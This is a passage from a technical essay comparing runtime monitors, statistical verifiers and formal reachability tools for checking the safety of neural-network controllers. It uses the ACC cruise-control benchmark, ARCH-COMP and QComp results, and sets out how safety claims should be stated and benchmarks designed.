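# Comparing Safety-Assurance Methods for Learned Controllers Against a Runtime-Monitoring Baseline

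## What monitors, statistical verifiers and formal tools say about a learned controller

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that has learned from data or by trial and error how to turn observations into actions, such as radar readings into braking. Engineers can check its safety with three families of methods. A runtime monitor checks the controller as it operates and raises an alarm when it detects or predicts trouble. A statistical verifier samples many runs and bounds the probability of failure. A formal tool takes a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings and searches for a proof that failure is impossible in that model. Monitors usually need the fewest resources, so they are a sensible baseline for judging whether the other methods add enough to justify the extra resources. But an alarm, a failure probability and a proof are different kinds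 of evidence, so the methods' scores can't be compared directly.

All of these methods consider the network together with the plant, which is the physical system that the controller steers, or a model or simulator of that system. Controller and plant form a closed loop: each action changes the plant's state, which determines the controller's next observation. Errors can build up over time or cancel out, so a network's accuracy on separate inputs is weak evidence of how the loop will behave. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing monitors on this ground, because they look for mispredictions by the learned component instead of violations of a safety requirement by the whole system. The specification is that requirement stated precisely enough to compute. An episode is one run of the closed loop from an initial state to a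 fixed end, and its log records the states, observations, actions, times and random seeds.

### The cruise-control benchmark

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a good running example. It holds a car, called the "ego" car, at a set speed and slows it down when the car ahead gets too near. ACC is a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems with continuous motion, discrete switching or both. The competition is billed as friendly, and several category reports in EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), the listing of that year's papers, explicitly leave the tools unranked. None of the listed categories is for runtime monitors, so anyone who wants a monitor as the baseline has to add one to an existing benchmark.

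The neural-network-control category covers closed loops in which a neural network steers a plant with known equations. Its tools try to prove or refute a specification for every initial state in a given set. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) were tested on 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). In the falsification category, tools search for an input that makes an executable model violate a requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "always" and "within two seconds". Eight tools took part in 2026, with ten attempts at each requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per attempt (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

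ACC belongs to the neural-network-control category. Its state consists of six numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. If v is a car's speed, a its acceleration and c the acceleration that its controller commands, then

a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001 v²

where a′ is the rate at which the acceleration changes. The car therefore approaches the commanded acceleration with a lag of about half a second, and air drag takes a little off. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons each. Every 0.1 s it reads the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed, and it outputs a new command.

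At the start the lead car is somewhere between 90 and 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the ego car between 10 and 11 m at 30 to 30.2 m/s. Neither is accelerating. Then the lead car brakes with a command of −2 m/s². The claim is that for the next 5 s, or 50 decisions by the network, the gap never falls below

required distance = 10 + 1.4 × ego speed

in metres. *OVERT* (2021) writes the same inequality, for a different set of initial states, as a temporal-logic formula with an "always" operator over time steps 1 to 55. Sasaki and colleagues introduce the question as whether there is a collision, but the formula is much stricter than that. At 30 m/s the required distance is 52 m, so a gap of 51 m already counts as a violation with the cars nowhere near touching.

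Most of the methods in this field work with a number called robustness, which gives more information than a yes or no. For ACC, it is the smallest value, over the 5 s, of the actual distance minus the required distance. A positive robustness means the episode satisfied the specification with that many metres to spare, and a negative one means it fell short by that many metres at its worst moment.

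At the start, the smallest possible gap is 90 − 11 = 79 m, and the largest required distance, which applies to the fastest ego car, is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m. The smallest initial margin is therefore 79 − 52.28 = 26.72 m. Because robustness is the minimum margin over time, no episode that starts from this corner of the initial set can have a robustness above 26.72 m.

How much of the margin does the braking use up? Suppose the ego car ignores the lead car and simply holds 30.2 m/s. By the equation above, a lead car that starts at 32 m/s covers about 139 m in 5 s while the ego car covers 151 m. The gap shrinks from 79 to about 67 m, and the robustness is still almost 15 m. So a car that never brakes satisfies the specification from the worst starting point. ACC in its 2026 form is a forgiving benchmark: a proof of the claim excludes a controller that speeds up badly at the wrong moment,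 and leaves it open whether the controller brakes well. (The same car would break the distance rule about 6.6 s after the braking began, which is outside the claim.)

### What a monitor does with a live run

*Safe AI* (2022) defines runtime verification as using a monitor to observe the concrete execution of a system and check it for violations of stipulated properties. The simplest ACC monitor takes the radar distance every 0.1 s, subtracts 10 and then 1.4 times the speedometer reading, and raises a timestamped alarm if the result is negative. Otherwise it outputs nothing. It needs one live run and two sensors, but not the network's weights or the equations of motion. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) therefore recommends the technique for black-box systems, where an execution trace may be all that is available.

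A useful monitor has to predict a violation early enough for a fallback (a simpler controller or a safe manoeuvre) to take over. The time between the alarm and the violation is the lead time. Prediction reintroduces a model, even if it is only the assumption that both cars will continue as they are. For the ego car that holds its speed, a monitor that extrapolates two seconds ahead without error raises an alarm at about 4.6 s for the violation at 6.6 s. The safety claim covers only the first 5 s, when no violation occurs, so the alarm counts as a false alarm under that claim. A formal tool could correctly prove the same episode safe over those 5 s, and it would disagree with the monitor only because the two methods cover different stretches of time.

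More elaborate monitors compute bounds as the system runs. Xiang (2021), *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, presents one and tests it on an ACC system. Some quantities, such as a car's acceleration, may have no sensor, so the monitor keeps a lower and an upper bound on every state variable. To carry these bounds through the network, it separates the positive weights from the negative ones. For example, if a neuron doubles an input between 1 and 2 and subtracts an input between 0 and 3, its smallest value is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and its largest is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. Repeating this layer by layer gives bounds on the command. The monitor then advances the state bounds with the plant's equations and corrects them with each new measurement. If the design meets certain conditions on the plant and the correction terms, the true state always stays within the bounds. This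 is a stronger output than an alarm alone, but it requires more knowledge: the plant's equations, the network's weights and limits on the external inputs. The bounds also cover only the current state, so a monitor would have to extend them forward to warn of a violation two seconds away.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a safety certificate, a function meant to guarantee that the system stays within a safe set, over a short horizon ahead of the current state. This monitor repeatedly does a small formal proof, so it differs from formal tools only in scope, checking the states near the current one rather than all the states that the claim covers.

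All of this requires a formula to check, which may not exist for a network that classifies camera images. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes a monitor that compares current behaviour with stored regions of good and bad past behaviour. An alarm from this monitor indicates only that current behaviour resembles earlier failures, which is much weaker evidence than a measurement showing that the gap is 3 m too short. ACC avoids this problem because its safe gap can be written as a formula.

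### What a statistical verifier does with a sampler

A statistical verifier needs a source of as many episodes as the test requires, normally a simulator, and a probability distribution over the initial states and any disturbances. The ACC benchmark supplies only ranges, so whoever runs the verifier must choose a distribution, such as a uniform one over the initial set, and the result depends on that choice.

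A statistical verifier draws an initial state, runs the closed loop for 5 s, computes the robustness, records whether it is negative, and repeats. If the true probability of failure were 1% or more, the chance of 299 independent episodes all being safe would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. After 299 safe episodes, the verifier can therefore report with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1%. The section on failure rates covers runs that include failures. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) describes the guarantee as high confidence that the system satisfies a specification with a probability the user chooses, and stresses how little computation this takes compared with formal verification. The network can be a black box of any size, provided that it runs fast enough.

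A statistical verifier's bound applies to a population of episodes and allows for exceptions. For example, a controller might fail only when the lead car starts in the first metre of its 20 m range and the ego car starts in the last 10 cm of its one-metre range. Under uniform sampling, this happens in 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.5% of episodes. About 22% of experiments with 299 episodes would contain no failures and correctly report a failure rate "below 1%". If cars start in these positions more often in real traffic than under uniform sampling, the failure rate on the road would be higher, and the verifier's bound would not apply to it.

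Falsification tools also run simulations, but their results are not failure rates. Most of them use robustness to steer the search, so they favour the area around an episode that ends with 3 m to spare over one that ends with 20 m. The share of violating episodes therefore measures how good the search is. Part-X, a tool in the 2026 competition, also tries to provide 95% confidence bounds on the fraction of the input space that violates the requirement. In one benchmark, five cars chase one another and neighbours must stay more than 7.5 distance units apart. Khandait and colleagues list violations in nine of ten attempts on this benchmark, yet give lower and upper bounds of zero. An upper bound of zero can hardly be right if the violating inputs fill any region at all. Part-X derives its estimates from a statistical approximation of the robustness function, so the bounds are presumably only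 as good as that approximation. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these figures in depth.

### What a formal tool does with a model

A formal tool proves a claim from a model of the system, without driving a car or sampling episodes. It needs the plant's equations, the network's weights, the full initial set and the specification. For ACC, it starts with the whole box of initial states. At each of 50 steps, it computes the set of commands the network could give from anywhere in the current box, then moves the box forward by 0.1 s under all of those commands. The resulting reachable set contains every state the modelled closed loop can enter during those steps. If the distance exceeds the required distance throughout that set, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many episodes in the model.

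Exact sets soon become too complicated to compute, so most tools use a simpler, larger set that encloses the exact one. A proof from such a tool can still be sound, meaning that its verdict is never wrong, because if the larger set is safe, so is the exact set inside it. But if the larger set touches the forbidden region, the exact set may or may not touch it, so a third, inconclusive result is possible. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that handles this case by running 1,000 simulations from random initial states. It returns "unsafe" with a counterexample if any simulation violates the specification, and "unknown" otherwise.

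All four tools proved the ACC claim in 2026, in times from 0.12 s (immrax) to 3.2 s (CORA). However, Sasaki and colleagues note that immrax treats the network as acting continuously, whereas the benchmark has it issue a command every 0.1 s. This difference did not change the ACC result, but on a pendulum benchmark the continuous version failed a specification that the other three tools proved for the sampled version.

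In an older version of ACC, the safety verdict depended heavily on the plant model. Tran and colleagues had the lead car brake with a command of −5 m/s² and started the cars closer together, with a smallest gap of 59 m against a required 52.7 m. With a linear plant, their tool proved the controller safe when the lead car started at 27 m/s or faster and found it unsafe below that. When they added the drag term, which changes the acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s² at 30 m/s, the tool found every case unsafe. Tran and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to the controller's training on the linear model. The drag may not fully explain the change, because the linear plant also moved in steps of 0.1 s while the other moved continuously. Either way, the "safe" verdict was correct for a model that left out a very small force, and a real car is subject to many small forces that no one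 has modelled.

### The monitor as baseline

The main reason to use the monitor as the baseline is that it can handle controllers the other methods cannot. Xiang cites an aircraft collision-avoidance network for which an early tool took more than 100 hours to verify some properties. Tools have become much faster since, but in the 2026 competition no network had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers, and some benchmarks were still hard. One requires a controller to bring a quadrotor to a set altitude. CORA verified this in 33 s, CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour after splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach returned "unknown". No tool verified the spacecraft-docking benchmark for its full initial set, although the simulations looked fine. The simple ACC monitor would do the same subtraction however large the network was. Even the design of Xiang's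 more demanding monitor does not depend on the network when all the network's inputs are measured, because the monitor can then run the same network on the same inputs.

A monitor also observes the real plant, including the effects of drag. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a project in which a robot arm that grasps space debris had 20 formal requirements. Runtime monitors caught faults that the researchers had injected, and the tests showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. A proof about the simulated model could not have revealed this. If a monitor can do this much with one subtraction every 0.1 s, it seems fair to require a more demanding method to show what it adds.

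Runtime monitoring is still an awkward baseline because a monitor's output describes only the current run. If a monitor raises no alarm during an episode that begins with a gap of 95 m, that is no evidence about an episode that begins at 79 m. An engineer can collect a thousand episodes without alarms and draw a conclusion about the next one, but that is a statistical argument in which traffic determines which episodes are sampled. It needs the same care about where the episodes came from as any other statistical argument.

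A monitor may also change the run. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), which has its own ACC example, the monitor stores a curve of the highest permitted speed at each distance and restricts the available commands (accelerate, cruise, decelerate, brake, stop) region by region along it. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) describes the simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a high-performance controller to a safe one. Both designs are sensible for a car, but they obscure how the learned controller would have behaved alone. If the fallback takes over at 4.6 s and the gap stays wide, one cannot tell from the log whether the learned controller would have braked in time. In a simulator, one can rerun the episode from the same random seed with the fallback switched off, but this is not possible on a road. Even a monitor that only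 observes uses computing time and energy on the car, and *Safe AI* identifies embedding the monitor without disturbing the system too much as the main challenge of deployment.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a research workshop, identifies the lack of ground truth at run time as the limitation of monitoring. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical states into the events that the monitor checks. In ACC, the radar does this translation. If it reads 3 m too long, the monitor will miss any violation smaller than 3 m, and a log made from the same radar will contain the same error. The true gap is available in a simulator, so the error shows up there.

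## Stating one claim that every method is tested on

An alarm, a failure probability and a proof can support or contradict one another only if they concern the same claim about the same closed loop. Whoever runs the comparison should write that claim down before running any tool, because seeing the results makes it tempting to settle an open detail in favour of one of them, for example by deciding that a violation between two control steps does not count.

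### What the claim has to fix

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses ten items to define a feedback loop with a neural controller: the number of state variables, the operating domain, the initial states, the equations for the next state, the possible disturbances, the controller, the length of a time step, the number of steps, the states to reach and the states to avoid. This list is a good template, although a statistical claim also needs a probability distribution. Here is a shortened version for the ACC benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues.

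| Item | What the benchmark fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | One network, five layers of 20 neurons | Nothing, if the claim identifies the file |
| Plant | Equations of motion with air drag | Differences between the equations and a real car |
| Initial states | Ranges for both cars' positions and speeds | Nothing |
| Disturbances | None; the lead car brakes with a command of exactly −2 m/s² | Sensor noise, other braking |
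| Control timing | A new command every 0.1 s, held in between | Computing delay |
| Horizon | 5 s | Nothing |
| Specification | Gap of at least 10 + 1.4 × ego speed | Whether a check at the control steps is enough |
| Distribution of episodes | None | All of it |

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes two ways to include disturbances in a claim. One can confine a disturbance to a bounded set and require safety for every value in it, or give it a probability distribution and require safety with high probability. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach for sensor noise, using a sensor model that returns every observation the noise could produce. With a radar error of up to 1 m, a true gap of 60 m would give the ACC controller any reading from 59 to 61 m, and the claim would have to hold for all of them.

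It also matters whether a disturbance may change during an episode. One ARCH-COMP benchmark adds an error of up to 0.0001 in either direction to a vehicle's acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that varies. The difference is probably negligible here, since the error shifts the speed by at most 0.001 over the benchmark's 10 s. But in a system that resonates, a small push that alternates at the right moments can build up a larger swing than a constant push of the same size.

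A statistical claim has to specify the distribution of episodes it covers. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* uses the software engineers' term "operational profile" for the probability of each input in use. The failure rate is then the total probability of the inputs on which the system fails. The rate also needs a unit, such as per episode or per hour. If the failure probability is 0.01% per 5-second episode and episodes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in an hour, or 720 episodes, is about 7%.

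### Three forms of claim

Let x be the initial state, w the disturbances during an episode, and ρ(x, w) the robustness of that episode. The claim that a formal tool tries to prove is

ρ(x, w) ≥ 0 for every x in the initial set and every w in the disturbance set.

A statistical verifier tests

P[ρ(x, w) < 0] ≤ p, with x and w drawn from a stated distribution,

and reports the result with confidence 1 − δ. This means that if the claim is false, the procedure wrongly accepts it with probability at most δ. The third form concerns the controller together with its monitor and fallback:

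P[ρ_M(x, w) < 0] ≤ q,

where ρ_M is the robustness of the episode with the monitor and fallback switched on.

The hypothetical ACC controller from earlier fails only in a small corner of the initial set, which accounts for 0.5% of uniformly sampled episodes. The worst-case claim is false because the controller fails when the lead car starts at 90.5 m and the ego car at 10.95 m. The statistical claim with p = 1% is still true, and a test with 15 failures in 3,000 episodes is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.8%. Both verdicts are right, but a table that lists "unsafe" in one column and "pass" in the next would make the tools appear to disagree.

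Adding a monitor that warns in time in nine out of ten failing episodes, with a fallback that then always keeps the distance, lowers the failure rate to 0.05%, so the monitored system passes with q = 0.1%. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every episode and brings the car to a halt would also pass, so the third form needs a second limit, on false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make a similar distinction between failures of omission, where a safety system does not act when it should, and failures of commission, where it acts without cause.

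### Which verdicts carry over

If the worst-case claim is proved, the failure rate is zero under the same model for every distribution that stays inside the initial and disturbance sets. The claim then holds for any subsets of these sets and any shorter horizon. A counterexample refutes the claim for any larger sets that contain these and for any longer horizon. For example, a car that breaks the distance rule within 5 s has also broken it within 10 s.

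When real conditions can fall outside the proved sets, the proof still guarantees that the failure rate is at most the probability of falling outside. That bound can be weak. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) compares two controllers for a simple system with two uncertain parameters, which lie inside a certain box with probability 0.91. One controller is stable everywhere in the box and the other is not. When parameters outside the box are also counted, the controller with the guarantee is unstable with probability 2.3%, about 112 times the other's figure. This is within the 9% bound, but ranking the two controllers by their worst-case guarantees would favor the riskier one.

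A statistical bound for one distribution can also give a bound for another, if we know how far apart the two are. If no set of episodes is more than k times as likely on the road as in the simulator, the failure rate on the road is at most k times the simulated rate. With k = 4, a bound of 0.8% becomes 3.2%. Without such a k, the simulated rate puts no limit on the failure rate on the road.

Even a failure rate of zero does not imply the worst-case claim, because isolated states could still fail and random sampling hits them with probability zero. A counterexample refutes the worst-case claim but gives little information about the rate. If robustness changes smoothly with the initial state, the states close to a clear violation also fail, so the rate is positive under uniform sampling, but it may be tiny.

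Success with a monitor does not establish that the controller is safe alone, because the fallback hides what the controller would have done. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes a safety filter whose guarantee would hold even for a terrible controller, because it rests on a property of the plant, namely that from every state in a safe set, some available action keeps the system in that set.

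Multiplying the controller's overall failure rate by the monitor's overall miss rate can underestimate how often a monitored system fails, because both may err more often in the same hard episodes. Suppose 10% of episodes are hard, the controller fails in 1% of those, the monitor misses 1% of those, and neither errs in easy episodes. Each then has an overall rate of 0.1%, and multiplying these gives one in a million. If the two err independently within the hard episodes, the true rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten times higher. Littlewood and Rushby give this variation in difficulty as the reason experiments with separately developed programs found that their failures were not independent.

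They also prove a product rule that does hold. The probability that both channels fail in a random episode is at most the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect, meaning that it could ever fail. A perfect second channel would prevent the pair from failing, and they make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect one fails whenever the first does. Their motivating case is the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where a software protection system of about 100,000 lines had to fail at most once in 1,000 demands and was paired with a much simpler hard-wired system. With a 1% chance that the simple system has a design fault, the bound would be one failure in 100,000 demands. However, an assessor's doubts about the two numbers may be linked, which complicates the calculation.

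*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, restricts the rule to cases where the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. A channel that only performed one subtraction every 0.1 s might qualify. But the second channel here also includes the radar and the fallback, so it would be imperfect if the radar measured distances as 3 m too long.

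### How QComp separated unequal guarantees

Competition organisers have the same problem when tools offer guarantees of different strength. QComp, for example, is a competition for tools that compute probabilities and expected values in formal models, such as models of network protocols. Some explore a model's states and calculate numerically, while others sample runs, as a statistical verifier does. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues) describes how the 2020 edition changed the rules.

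In 2019, a result counted as correct if its relative error was at most 0.001. For a true probability of 0.01, anything from 0.00999 to 0.01001 passed. Many tools used value iteration, which starts with a rough value for every state and improves it round by round. They stopped when a round changed no value by more than a fraction α of itself, but the remaining error can still be large when the last change is small. Suppose a model moves to its goal with probability 0.0001 in each step, moves to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise stays put. The true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. With α = 10⁻⁶, the setting the participants agreed on, value iteration stops at about 0.4975, which is off by 0.5%, five times the permitted error.

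Algorithms that keep a lower and an upper bound avoid this mistake, apart from rounding errors, but they were slower. The 2019 rule gave no credit for the guarantee, and Budde and colleagues write that it essentially penalised tools that used them for producing correct results.

The 2020 edition had five tracks, plus a variant of the fifth track in which each tool had ten minutes to get as close as it could.

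| Track | Permitted relative error | Strength of guarantee | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | Always | None (one tool, Storm) |
| Floating-point correct | 10⁻¹⁴ | Exact except for rounding | mcsta 9, Storm-static 7, Storm 3 |
| ε-correct | 10⁻⁶ | Always | Storm-static 1 |
| Probably ε-correct | 0.05 | With probability 0.95 | One each for Storm-static, PRISM and STAMINA |
| Often ε-correct | 0.001 | None required | More than in the track above |

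Storm-static is Storm without its automatic choice of algorithm. The rules let a tool enter a track with a weaker guarantee than its own, since the stronger guarantee implies the weaker one. For example, PRISM entered the "probably ε-correct" track with algorithms that are certain to meet the error limit. According to their QComp page, the organisers computed reference results with the most trustworthy method available, and participants could use any other tool to try to refute them.

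The results depended heavily on the permitted error. At 5%, modes, a sampling tool, needed only a few seconds for more than 20 benchmarks and was usually much faster than the numerical tools. At 0.1%, it was no longer competitive. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so tightening it from 5% to 0.1% takes about 2,500 times as many. For example, estimating a probability of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes roughly 150,000 samples at 5% and 380 million at 0.1%.

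*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 edition turned to more advanced problems and that four of its ten categories had no experiments. But the 2020 design would suit learned controllers well. Each form of claim would get its own table, and a method with a stronger guarantee could also enter the tables for weaker claims.

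### Two methods on one threshold claim

Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had made a more direct comparison in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* in 2004. They added a statistical method to PRISM, which already had a numerical one, and ran both on the same models and the same yes-or-no claims. One claim was that a network of two queues has less than a 50% chance of filling up within a time T. Another was that a cluster of workstations has less than a 10% chance of dropping below a minimum quality of service within T.

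A yes-or-no claim suits sampling because the test can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. For a threshold of 0.5, the test's settings have it decide whether the probability is at least 0.505 or at most 0.495, with a 1% limit on either kind of error. After each run, the test compares how probable the results so far would be at 0.505 and at 0.495, and it stops when one is at least 99 times the other. If every run gives the same answer, this takes 230 runs. If the true probability is exactly 0.5, it takes about 53,000 on average, and the 1% limit does not apply to the answer because 0.5 lies in the "indifference region" between the two hypotheses. The statistical method therefore tested a slightly relaxed version of the claim, while the numerical method worked to an error of 10⁻⁶.

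Neither method was better on every model. The numerical method needed memory in proportion to the number of states and could handle about 27 million states within 700 MB. The statistical method stored little more than the current state, so it never ran out of memory, and it did better on the workstation cluster. On the queues, the numerical method was clearly better for long time limits because it could stop once the model reached a steady state. Extra precision required almost no additional computation with the numerical method but a great deal with the statistical method. Younes and colleagues conclude that sampling, often seen as a last resort, can be a first resort when a quick answer with some uncertainty is useful.

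For a learned controller, testing whether the failure rate is below 1% is therefore a different task from estimating the rate, and a tool that does badly at estimation may do well at the test. A claim with a threshold should state the indifference region as well as the confidence.

### Same benchmark, different verdict

On the 2026 pendulum benchmark, immrax refuted a continuous version of the loop and the other three tools proved the sampled version, which shows how much can depend on the control timing. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, with an angular speed between 0 and 0.2 radians per second away from upright. From 0.5 s to 1 s, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The network sets a new torque every 0.05 s and holds it in between. The refutation is a simulation that starts at the largest allowed angle and speed, in which the pendulum is still outside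 the permitted range at 0.5 s.

With continuous feedback the torque follows the state at every instant, whereas a held torque lags behind it, so the verdicts concern different closed loops and can both be right. From that corner, the pendulum first moves the wrong way and then must swing back more than 0.175 radians within half a second, so a slight change in torque can decide the outcome. During the swing back, the held command is probably stronger than an updated one would be, which may be why the sampled version arrives in time. Sasaki and colleagues report the difference in feedback but give no mechanism.

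A table of running times would make this worse, because immrax's 0.028 s, next to 0.6 to 4.1 s for the other tools, would make it appear to have solved the same problem at least 20 times faster. A runtime monitor on a real pendulum would observe the sampled loop, including any computing delay from the hardware, so a claim about the continuous version would be the wrong one to compare it with.

In the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS, networks issue a climb or descent advisory every second, and the pilot can respond with up to three accelerations. The claim is that two aircraft avoid a near-collision over ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses. Because some tools cannot handle every choice, the organisers let them always use the middle acceleration or always use the worst, which brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, three tools verified the "middle" version,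 while CORA and CROWN-Reach refuted the "worst" version. The full claim is therefore false, because the pilot could make those worst choices. JuliaReach ran only the middle version, so its table shows a tick for a case in which the original claim fails.

A tick for the "worst" version would not prove the full claim either. Making the worst choice at each step does not necessarily produce the worst sequence, because a small change in altitude can lead the networks to issue a different advisory.

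Sampling does not remove the problem. Budde and colleagues note that choices without probabilities cannot be simulated directly, and their tool, modes, rejects models that contain them by default. Making the pilot choose at random would test yet another claim. If a collision required one particular sequence of ten choices, each with three options, a uniformly random pilot would produce it on average once in 59,049 episodes.

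Published results sometimes leave it unclear what a verdict means. In the attitude-control benchmark, a rigid body must not enter an unsafe set within 3 s, but according to the description, the aim is to show that this specification does not hold. The benchmark is reported as "verified" for three tools. For immrax, the result is "falsified" in the results table and "verified" in the text. The organisers currently distribute specifications as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard file format for stating the initial set, the type of property, the feedback connection and the control period. Such a format would probably have prevented this confusion.

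### Checking whether two published results concern the same claim

1. Did both groups use the same controller file? A shared benchmark name is not enough, and retraining changes the controller even if the architecture stays the same.
2. Are the plant equations the same, including small terms such as drag?
3. Does the controller act continuously or at intervals? If at intervals, how long are they, and is there a delay?
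4. Are the initial sets equal? If one contains the other, a proof carries over to the smaller set and a refutation to the larger one. CORA's tick for the CartPole benchmark, for example, belongs to a set with each side cut to 40% of its length.
5. Do disturbances and human choices range over every permitted value, follow one fixed rule or vary at random? Can they change during an episode?
6. Is the horizon the same, and does the specification apply at every instant or only at the control steps?
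7. Is the inequality the same, and does "verified" mean that the system avoids a set or that it reaches one?
8. If a result is a failure rate, what are the distribution, the unit, the threshold, the confidence and the indifference region?
9. Were a monitor and fallback active, and if so, how many false alarms did the claim allow?
10. If any answer differs, does a valid translation connect the two claims? If none does, the results belong in separate tables.

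## Choosing benchmarks, information, tuning and computing budgets

A comparison can be uninformative even when every method tests the same claim. The benchmark may contain no failures for a monitor to detect, or one team may spend weeks adjusting its tool to the test problems while another uses default settings. Whoever runs the comparison should also set the benchmarks, the information each method receives, the tuning rules and the computing budgets before the first run.

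### What a shared benchmark must contain

The three families use a benchmark in different ways, so a shared one needs more parts than any single family requires.

| Part | Runtime monitor | Statistical verifier | Formal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable simulator | Supplies test episodes | Supplies samples | Helps to find counterexamples |
| Equations and network weights | Optional, for prediction | Not needed | Essential |
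| Machine-readable specification | Defines a violation | Defines a failure | Defines what to prove |
| Distribution of episodes | Gives error rates a meaning | Essential | Not needed for a proof |
| Safe controllers | Reveal false alarms | Reveal bounds that are too loose | Reveal proofs the tool cannot complete |
| Unsafe controllers | Reveal missed failures | Reveal bounds that are too low | Reveal unsound proofs |

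The simulator and the equations must describe the same plant. Sasaki and colleagues define the ARCH-COMP neural-control benchmarks in continuous time and derive discrete-time versions by forward Euler integration, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. With steps of 0.1 s, the lead car in the ACC benchmark is about half a metre further along after 5 s than it is under the exact equations. This difference doesn't matter when the margin is 15 m, but a borderline episode could violate the specification in the model and satisfy it in the simulator.

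A machine-readable specification keeps teams from interpreting the requirement in their own ways. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that check neural networks without a plant, has had this problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the first version of its specification language, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, so the tools ended up accepting slightly different syntax. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

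*On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools* (Rozier, 2017) proposes a benchmark for monitors with three components: a stream of values for each variable, a requirement, and a stream of correct verdicts. The correct verdicts are the hardest to obtain, because computing them means solving the monitoring problem first. A simulator makes this much easier. For ACC, one can compute the correct verdicts from the true gap minus the required distance at every step, then add radar noise only to the values the monitor receives, so that the noise doesn't affect the correct verdicts.

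Safe and unsafe controllers should ideally come in pairs that share a plant and a specification. The double-pendulum benchmark almost provides such a pair, since CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved one of its two controllers safe and refuted the other. But the first controller must keep the state within one box for 1 s, and the second within a smaller box for 0.4 s, with a different control period. If a monitor did better on one of them, the specification might be the reason.

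### Gaps in the existing suites

No existing suite has all of these parts. ARCH-COMP's neural-control category comes closest, because it supplies equations, network files and closed loops. But its networks have at most a thousand neurons, and its only explicit noise is the tiny acceleration error in the unicycle benchmark. A statistical verifier would have little to sample except starting points, for which the benchmarks give no distribution.

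ACC is a poor test of a monitor. All four tools verified it, so no episode in the model violates the specification. Every alarm is therefore a false alarm, and a monitor that never raises one would get a perfect score.

A longer horizon of 7.5 s would make this a better test of a monitor, because a car that holds its speed would fail in some episodes and not in others. Such a car breaks the distance rule from every permitted starting point, at some time between 6.6 s and 8.6 s. The 2026 proofs stop at 5 s, so the tools would have to verify the actual network again for the longer period.

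Other benchmarks contain violations, but some leave little time for a warning. In the airplane benchmark, JuliaReach found a violation within seven control periods, or 0.7 s, when every variable started at its highest value. In the double pendulum benchmark, it found one within 18 periods of 0.02 s, or 0.36 s. No monitor could give a longer warning from those starting points. If the fallback needs one second, even a perfect monitor would be counted as missing these failures.

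Several benchmarks require the system to reach a goal, and failure to do so is hard to detect early. For example, the unicycle has 10 s to reach a small target set, and Sasaki and colleagues note that in simulations it gets there only at the last moment. A monitor that only checks the specification can't detect a failure until the deadline, when a warning is useless. A monitor that predicts the outcome could raise an alarm earlier, but it would do much the same work as a formal tool.

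Spacecraft docking is probably the most useful of the 12 for a comparison of this kind. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

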